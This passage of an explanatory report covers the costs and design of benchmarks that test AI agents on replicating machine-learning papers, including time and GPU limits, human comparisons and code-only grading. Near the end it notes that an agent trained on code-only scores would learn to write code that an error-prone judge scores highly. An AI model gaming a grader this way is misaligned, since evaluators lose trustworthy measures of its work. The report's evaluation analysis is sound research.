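| Execution | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| Result Match | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The extra day added no correct code, but o1 got slightly more of its experiments to run. These differences are small, and each figure comes from only two or three runs per paper.

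For the human comparison, OpenAI recruited eight machine learning PhDs and PhD students. It collected three independent attempts at each of four papers, assigning people to the papers they felt most confident about. Participants got the same materials as the agents and nearly the same instructions. They worked part-time over four weeks and recorded their hours, including time when experiments ran unattended overnight. After the first week, OpenAI graded the attempts and let only the best one for each paper continue. Most participants had an A10 GPU, but OpenAI supplied a faster A100 for four attempts because no A10 was available.

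OpenAI graded copies of the human work at several points and compared them with o1's work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. o1 was ahead at first, since it wrote a lot of code in the first hour while people were probably still reading the paper. After that its score hardly rose, and people overtook it after 24 hours. On the three papers that people worked on for 48 hours, they scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

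This comparison favours people in some ways. Their score comes from the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average. They could also think about the paper between sessions without recording the time. But judging by o1's results on all 20 papers, choosing its best runs would add only about five points, and the gap is nearly 15. Experts were probably better than o1 over two days, at least on papers they felt confident about.

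OpenAI found that experts were better than o1 at replicating papers with a 48-hour limit, but it would have found the opposite with a one-hour limit. A builder who wants to know whether agents can do long research projects needs a limit long enough for such differences to appear.

### Do agents run out?

In RECLAIM, agents rarely came close to their GPU limits. Salunkhe and colleagues granted 10,208 H100-hours across 400 runs, and the agents used 1,888 of them, or 18%. Failed attempts used 29% of their budgets on average. In the highest budget band, where each run had 96 H100-hours, agents used 6.2% of the hours granted and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues conclude that computing power isn't what limits these agents.

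But unused hours don't show that the budgets were larger than the experiments needed. The average agent used 472 H100-hours, 41% of the estimated total for the 100 experiments. In the highest band, the average run used about six H100-hours on an experiment estimated to need at least 32. If the estimates are roughly right, the agent in most of these runs stopped long before it could have finished the experiment. A builder who cut the budgets to match this use would make the tasks impossible for a better agent.

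Better agents also spent more:

| Agent | Papers reproduced | Share of GPU budget spent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 of 100 | 26% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 23 of 100 | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 13 of 100 | 16% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 10 of 100 | 10% |

Four agents are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because an agent that can't install the software never reaches a long training run. As agents improve, the GPU limit will affect more of them.

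Agents also stop early on tasks outside replication. Salunkhe and colleagues cite MirrorCode, a benchmark where agents rebuild a program after studying its behaviour. In 97.4% of MirrorCode runs, the agent submitted its work before using half of its token budget.

In NatureBench, by contrast, Wang and colleagues examined 900 runs by ten agents, about 610 of which failed to match the published result. They attributed 24.4% of these failures, or roughly 150 runs, mainly to insufficient budget or time. The most common cause was choosing the wrong method, at 45.1%.

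Wang and colleagues also ran a version much closer to a replication task, to check that their tasks were sound. The agent got the original paper and had to reproduce its method within the same limits. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on 30 of the 90 tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 21. They attributed the remaining failures to the uniform limits and the agents' abilities.

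Both findings can be true, because the limits work differently. Salunkhe and colleagues set each budget according to the experiment and counted only the time when the agent held a GPU. NatureBench gives every task four hours, whatever the original work required, and counts the time the agent spends reading, thinking and writing code. The clock stops only while the scoring software runs. Even the best agent therefore cannot use a method that takes six hours to train.

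The tasks also differ in how much an agent can gain by continuing. A RECLAIM agent is finished once it recovers the target number. A NatureBench agent can submit repeatedly, see its score each time and look for a better method, so it can always use more time. Someone who reads a failed run and blames the time limit is making a judgement without having tested whether the agent would have succeeded with eight hours.

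### Stronger models

o1 is now an old model, and its early plateau may say little about current ones. Chen and colleagues describe a run in which AiScientist kept improving for most of a day. The task was to detect insults in online comments. Over 23 hours, AiScientist carried out 74 rounds of experiments and beat its own best result 18 times. Its score on a standard measure of how well a program separates two classes, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.903 to 0.982. This is a single example from a benchmark of data science competitions, where an agent can check its score after every change. Replication seldom gives such clear feedback, but the example does show that an agent can make good use of a 24-hour limit.

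On PaperBench, they found that how an agent was organised mattered more than how much it spent. All of these agents had 24 hours and an H20 for each paper:

| Agent | Model | PaperBench score | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first agent | GLM-5 | 22.6% | $4.90 |
| IterativeAgent | GLM-5 | 22.4% | $54.90 |
| AiScientist | GLM-5 | 33.7% | $12.20 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 29.5% | $33.05 |

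With the GLM-5 model, IterativeAgent cost 11 times as much as OpenAI's first agent and did no better. With Gemini-3-Flash, it cost about four times as much and scored 1.3 points higher. AiScientist did better than both agents with either model and cost less than IterativeAgent. When the researchers removed its system of shared files, its score fell by 6.4 points, and they report that most of the loss came in the later rounds of improvement. Agents may therefore level off because they lose track of what they have already tried, in which case a longer time limit alone won't help.

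Falck and colleagues provide some evidence that strong agents get different amounts done within the same short limit. One Replica task is about how the amount of training data affects a model that predicts forces between atoms. Given an hour on the same slice of a GPU, Faraday trained five times with each amount of data and reported the spread, while the best attempt by Codex with GPT-5.5 trained once with each amount. Like the Voyager example, this is a task where Faraday did especially well.

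None of these results shows how a current frontier model's replication score changes during a run. To find out, someone could repeat OpenAI's 36-hour experiment with a 2026 model and grade its work at the same points.

### What a full evaluation costs

Starace and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a 12-hour run with o1 cost $400 in model use and that grading it cost another $66. They recommend several runs per paper because the scores vary so much. On the paper about physics-informed neural networks, for example, o1's three runs with IterativeAgent scored 21%, 0% and 29%. With three runs on each of the 20 papers, the total is

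$$20 \times 3 \times (\$400 + \$66) = \$27{,}960$$

This leaves out the GPUs and any API credit that the experiments used. The 60 runs would need at most 720 hours on an A10, which comes to less than $200 at RECLAIM's conversion factor and price of $2 per H100-hour. Rental prices may be higher, but the GPUs would still be a small part of the total. API credit could add much more, up to $60,000 if every run had its own $1,000 and spent it all. Most papers don't need API credit, so a builder should probably set this limit separately for each paper.

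Prices have fallen since then. Chen and colleagues report that a full PaperBench evaluation costs about $832 with GPT-5.4 as the grader. This appears to cover only grading, at about $42 per paper. Adding $33.05 per paper for Codex brings the total to roughly $1,500 for one pass through the benchmark and $4,500 for three, about a sixth of the 2025 figure.

The average run in RECLAIM cost $12.21, a small fraction of o1's $400, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. RECLAIM used cheaper models, and its agents had to recover only one result per paper, often with the official code. The $12.21 also excludes grading.

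Language models accounted for nearly all of the cost of running o1 on PaperBench, whereas GPUs accounted for 78% of the cost in RECLAIM. There, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used $15 of tokens and $1,338 of GPU time across all its runs. The GPU budget therefore matters more when cheap models run experiments that need a lot of computing, and the token budget matters more when expensive models run small experiments.

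### Choosing the limits

The best way to choose a time limit is to run a pilot. The builder could take a few papers that aren't in the final benchmark, give the strongest available agent two or three times the planned limit, and save a copy of its work every hour. Grading five saved copies for each of five papers would cost about $1,050 at the 2026 price. If the score is still rising at the planned limit, the limit is too short. The builder should check the scores for each kind of leaf separately, since o1's total score hardly changed while its Execution score rose by more than half.

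A flat curve needs more investigation because the agent may have given up. Preventing the agent from stopping helped o1 but hurt Claude. The agent should also be able to see how much of each budget remains. Starace and colleagues found that none of their agents planned well around the time limit. NatureBench lets an agent ask how much time is left, and RECLAIM shows the agent its remaining GPU-hours after each use.

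The GPU limit should leave room for errors in the estimate and for at least one failed attempt. RECLAIM's budgets add up to 2.2 times the estimates, but the bands spread this slack very unevenly. A simple alternative is to multiply the estimate *E* by a fixed factor and set a minimum:

$$\text{limit} = \max(8,\ 3E)$$

An experiment estimated at 0.07 H100-hours would still get 8, and one estimated at 96 would get 288 instead of 96. The factor of three is a guess that a pilot could improve. Generous limits cost little if agents leave most of them unused, but the builder must be able to afford the worst case. If every RECLAIM run had used its full budget, the GPUs would have cost about $20,400 instead of $3,776.

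The builder should publish what the agents spent along with their scores. The most useful figure is the share of runs that hit each limit, because it shows how often agents ran out of budget rather than stopping on their own. The agent with the cheapest runs can also cost more per success. MiniMax-M2.7 was the cheapest agent in RECLAIM at $6.17 per run, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $13.66. But MiniMax succeeded so rarely that each reproduced paper cost $61, compared with $50 for DeepSeek.

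If the builder also tests people, those people should get the same GPU, rerun limit and number of hours as the agents, with the hours counted the same way. The scoring should match too, so if the human score is the best of three attempts, the agent's score should be as well.

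## Code-only and other cheaper variants

Even with sensible limits, testing several agents several times on a full benchmark can cost more than a small research group can afford. A builder can save more by grading code without running it, using fewer papers, or grading in less detail.

### PaperBench Code-Dev

OpenAI released a code-only variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, alongside the full benchmark. The agent must still write the code for a paper's experiments, but nobody runs the submission. OpenAI drops the Execution and Result Match leaves, so the judge checks only whether the source code correctly implements each remaining requirement. The agent doesn't need a GPU because it has no experiments to run.

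Starace and colleagues found that this cut the cost of grading from $66 to about $10 per paper. They also expected runs to take half as long, which would halve the $400 that a run with o1 cost in 2025, but this was a guess and not a measurement. For one run on each of the 20 papers, the total falls by slightly more than half:

$$20 \times (\$400 + \$66) = \$9{,}320 \qquad\qquad 20 \times (\$200 + \$10) = \$4{,}200$$

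The saving is probably larger at 2026 prices, because grading now makes up more of the total. By Chen and colleagues' figures, 20 runs of Codex with GPT-5.5 cost $661, plus $832 for grading. If a code-only version cut both by the same proportions as in 2025, the total would fall from $1,493 to about $457.

Skipping the clean rerun adds almost nothing to these savings because the scripts in OpenAI's tests were so short. Rerunning one submission for each paper cost under a dollar at the rate used for RECLAIM. The rerun would cost much more if agents' scripts trained large models.

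### What remains of the rubrics

Code-Dev keeps 3,674 of PaperBench's 8,316 leaf requirements, or 44%. The share varies widely between papers:

| Paper | All leaves | Code Development leaves | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed neural networks | 1,963 | 126 | 6% |
| Sample-specific masks | 331 | 87 | 26% |
| RICE (reinforcement learning) | 361 | 178 | 49% |
| Functional reward encodings | 437 | 306 | 70% |
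| What Will My Model Forget? | 921 | 872 | 95% |

The average share per paper is 53%, which is more relevant than the overall 44% because each paper counts equally towards the benchmark's score. Code-Dev covers nearly all of the rubric for the paper on forgetting, but almost none of the rubric for the paper on physics-informed networks, which mostly checks whether the agent ran a long list of training comparisons.

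Leaf counts ignore the weights, but the published scores allow a rough estimate of the code leaves' share of the total weight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4% on Code Development and almost nothing on the other two kinds of leaf, so nearly all of its full score of 21.0% must have come from code. That would make the code leaves' share a little under 60%.

Removing the non-code leaves also raises the score for the same work. The submission in the earlier example scored 47%, with full marks for the data (weight 1), 60% for the methods (weight 3) and nothing for the results (weight 2). If the first two branches contain only code leaves and the third has none, the code-only version drops the third branch and the same submission scores 70%. A reader who mistakes a code-only score for a full one will think the agent is much better than it is.

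### Predicting the full score

Starace and colleagues compared o1's scores on the two versions and found a correlation of 0.48, which they call weak. Their best-fitting line, with scores written as fractions, is

$$\text{full score} = 0.45 \times \text{code-only score} + 0.05$$

Squaring the correlation gives 0.23, so differences in the code-only score account for about 23% of the variation in the full score.

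For a paper where o1 scores 60% on code, the line predicts a full score of 32%. If each point in the comparison is one paper, the typical error is about 10 percentage points, so the true score could easily be 22% or 42%. Guessing o1's average full score for every paper would give a typical error of 11 points, which is only slightly larger. With only 20 papers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.76.

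The line is much more accurate for o1's average. It predicts 24.5% from the average code-only score of 43.4%, and the real average was 24.4%. But this isn't evidence that the method works, because a line fitted in the usual way always passes through the averages of the data it was fitted to.

These figures measure how well code-only scores predict which papers will be hard for an agent. A builder is more likely to want to know which of two agents is better, and code-only scores were very good at predicting that in 2025. Across the ten combinations of model, agent and time limit that OpenAI tested, the correlation between the Code Development score and the full score is 0.99, mainly because the full score includes the code leaves and these agents earned very little from anything else.

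This agreement would not hold among agents that differ mainly in how well they run experiments. In one small example, the extra day that OpenAI gave o1 helped it get more experiments to run but added no correct code, so a code-only evaluation would have shown no benefit.

### Writing code and getting it to run

The scores for each kind of leaf show how far apart these skills were in 2025:

| | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
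|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's first agent | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, OpenAI's first agent | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Claude wrote far more correct code than o1, but o1 got three times as many of the required experiments to run, by weight. A code-only test would have shown only Claude's advantage. The gap between writing code and reproducing results also appeared among human experts, who met almost three quarters of the code requirements in up to 48 hours of work but matched less than a tenth of the results. Some may have run out of time for long experiments.

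Code can look right and still crash. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* describes how o4-mini, an OpenAI model, turned code from published repositories into short examples of single techniques. Only 52% of the examples ran at first, but all of them ran after the model had repeatedly run and corrected them. When people checked the finished examples, only 75% exactly matched the intended technique. A grader would need to both read and run the code to reliably catch crashes and mismatches.

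The evidence on whether the gap persists in 2026 is mixed. Chen and colleagues give a total score for each paper without separating the three kinds of leaf. On the physics-informed networks paper, their agent AiScientist scored 58.8% with the GLM-5 model, compared with o1's 16.8% in 2025. Only 6% of that paper's leaves are about code, so unless those leaves have a very large weight, AiScientist must have got many of the experiments to run.

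In RECLAIM, agents failed on most papers even when they had the official code. This suggests that running experiments is still a serious obstacle, at least for the cheaper models that Salunkhe and colleagues tested.

The correlation of 0.48 also comes from a 2024 model and could be higher or lower for current agents. Anyone who has run the full benchmark can get a good estimate of it without further runs, because the judge has already graded the code leaves. For o1, the Code Development score from the full benchmark was 43.3%, almost the same as its Code-Dev score.

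### Grading code by reading it

A code-only benchmark depends entirely on the judge's ability to read code, which is its weakest skill. OpenAI's judge had an F1 of only 0.72 on code requirements, where random guessing gets 0.45. Using o1, a more expensive judge available at the time, raised the F1 to only 0.74 and increased the cost of grading a submission from $66 to $830. If a submission is too long for the judge to read in full, it reads only the files that seem most relevant to the requirement, up to ten, and can miss mistakes in the rest.

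In the full benchmark, the clean rerun offsets some of these errors. If the judge approves a function that crashes, the submission keeps credit for that function but can lose credit for every experiment that needs it. The code-only version has no rerun to offset the judge's mistake.

Code requirements also depend heavily on information that papers leave out. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared 8,921 requirements from PaperBench's rubrics with the text of the papers. The papers fully specified 45.4% of all requirements but only 37.3% of the code requirements, the lowest figure for any kind. Missing settings, such as learning rates, made up about a quarter of the gaps. Agents have more information than these figures reflect, because they also get the addendum. But an agent that fills a gap with its own sensible value can fail a code leaf even if its experiment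 would have shown the same trend as the paper's. It could earn credit for that trend in the full version of PaperBench, but not in Code-Dev.

For papers without official code, *Paper2Code* uses a grading method that is cheaper still, because nobody has to write a rubric or run the code. But the same model chooses and applies the requirements, so a misreading of the paper can affect both the requirements and the verdict.

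PaperCoder, the system from Paper2Code, does well on Code-Dev. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* reports that it scored 42.3% on five papers with o3-mini, while OpenAI's IterativeAgent scored 24.6% with the same model and a one-hour limit. PaperCoder follows a fixed procedure designed to produce a whole repository, which suits a test that rewards covering as many requirements as possible. The result is good evidence that PaperCoder writes code for more of what a paper describes than IterativeAgent does, but it doesn't show how many of PaperCoder's repositories would run.

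### Using fewer papers

Those five papers are the "lite" subset, which OpenAI defines in PaperBench's code repository. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* used only this subset because more papers would have cost too much. The subset covers several fields, including reinforcement learning, simulation and language models, and has 590 code leaves.

An average over five papers has about twice the standard error of an average over 20, and one unusual paper can dominate it. For example, when OpenAI's first agent ran on o3-mini, access to the researchers' code library raised its average score by 6.7 points. But its score rose by 24.3 points on one paper, about how a training method makes a language model less toxic, and by an average of 2.3 on the other four. The toxicity paper has 36 code leaves, the fewest of the five.

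A subset can even change which agent comes first. Averaging Chen and colleagues' full scores over the lite papers gives a different ranking from the whole benchmark:

| Agent | All 20 papers | Five lite papers |
|---|---|---|
| AiScientist with GLM-5 | 33.7% | 32.2% |
| AiScientist with Gemini-3-Flash | 30.5% | 32.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 29.5% | 34.3% |

Codex ranks last across all 20 papers but first on the five in the lite subset. With one run per paper, none of these differences is large enough to be sure about, but a team that used only the lite subset could easily have chosen the wrong agent.

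OpenAI has also used a smaller set of PaperBench papers in its system cards, the documents it publishes about testing new models. For the open-weight gpt-oss models, it used ten papers that each need less than 10 gigabytes of external data. In December 2025, it tested GPT-5.2-Codex on a set chosen by the same rule, now called PaperBench-10, and reported that the model scored the highest of any OpenAI model so far. The descriptions of these tests still mention running experiments, so the tests save money by using fewer papers, not by skipping execution.

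The limit on data makes the benchmark easier to set up, but it also means the ten papers aren't a random sample. For example, it excludes any paper that needs the full ImageNet dataset, which takes up well over 100 gigabytes. An agent's score on the ten papers is therefore weaker evidence of how well it can replicate large computer vision experiments.

In both cases, OpenAI turned browsing off. It had done the same in April 2025 for o3 and o4-mini, explaining that information about the published papers is available online. The system card for those models doesn't mention a subset. Turning browsing off makes it harder to find the official code, but it also stops the agent from looking up documentation or related papers. o1 scored 23% without browsing and 24.4% using IterativeAgent with a browser, so the restriction may not have mattered much for that model, though the two tests may have differed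 in other ways. o4-mini scored 24% and o3 only 18%.

PaperBench is no longer among the self-improvement tests in the March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI tested that model on changes to a large internal code repository, past research problems inside the company and data science competitions.

### Grading in less detail

Another way to save money is to keep all the requirements but grade them in larger groups. Starace and colleagues tried this by cutting off the rubric tree at a set depth and merging everything below each node at that depth into a single item. The judge then scores each merged item between 0 and 1 instead of passing or failing every leaf.

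The researchers tested the method on one submission, an attempt at the RICE paper. Cutting the tree off at the third level made grading ten times cheaper and gave nearly the same total score as the full rubric. At $6.60 per paper, this would cost less than Code-Dev's grading while still covering execution and results. But one submission is very little evidence, and they mention that the method performed badly in other cases. They expect it to become more useful as judges improve.

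Coarser grading that cut grading costs tenfold would have saved only 13% of the cost of an evaluation with o1 in 2025, because the runs were so expensive. For Codex at 2026 prices, it would cut the total roughly in half, from $1,493 to $744, so it is worth testing again with a current judge and many more submissions. A builder would have to avoid merging different kinds of leaf, since a single mark for code, execution and results would hide the gap between them. Grouping leaves of the same kind within each branch would keep the three scores separate, though it would probably cost a little more.

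### What a code-only score is good for

Code-only grading is most useful while developing an agent. A team that changes how its agent reads papers can run the old and new versions on the same papers with the same judge, and see which code requirements the new version starts or stops meeting. The team needs several runs per paper to tell real differences from chance. o1's Code-Dev score had a standard error of 0.8 points, so if two versions had similar errors, a difference of less than about two points could be chance.

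A code-only evaluation can also save money by ruling agents out early. An agent that can't write most of a paper's code is unlikely to obtain its results, so a very low code-only score may be enough reason to skip the full evaluation. Agents with high scores still need the full evaluation because they may fail to run the code they wrote.

For the same reason, a code-only score can't support a claim that an agent replicated a paper. It is also a poor basis for deciding whether a model has reached a safety framework's threshold for autonomous research. Research involves getting experiments to work and noticing when they go wrong, and Code-Dev grades neither. Chen and colleagues found that AiScientist's higher-scoring runs on the full benchmark spent more of their steps on checking the work. A code-only evaluation gives an agent less reason to check its work.

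Training an agent on code-only scores would be even riskier. The agent would learn to write code that the judge scores highly, and the judge is often wrong about code. If full experiments are too expensive to run during training, scaled-down ones would still catch code that crashes.

A team with little money could use code-only grading for most of its development, preferably on papers outside the test set, and pay for a full evaluation of only the final version. At 2026 prices, ten code-only rounds on five papers would cost about $1,140, and one full evaluation on all 20 papers would cost about $1,490. The team should then publish the three kinds of score separately.
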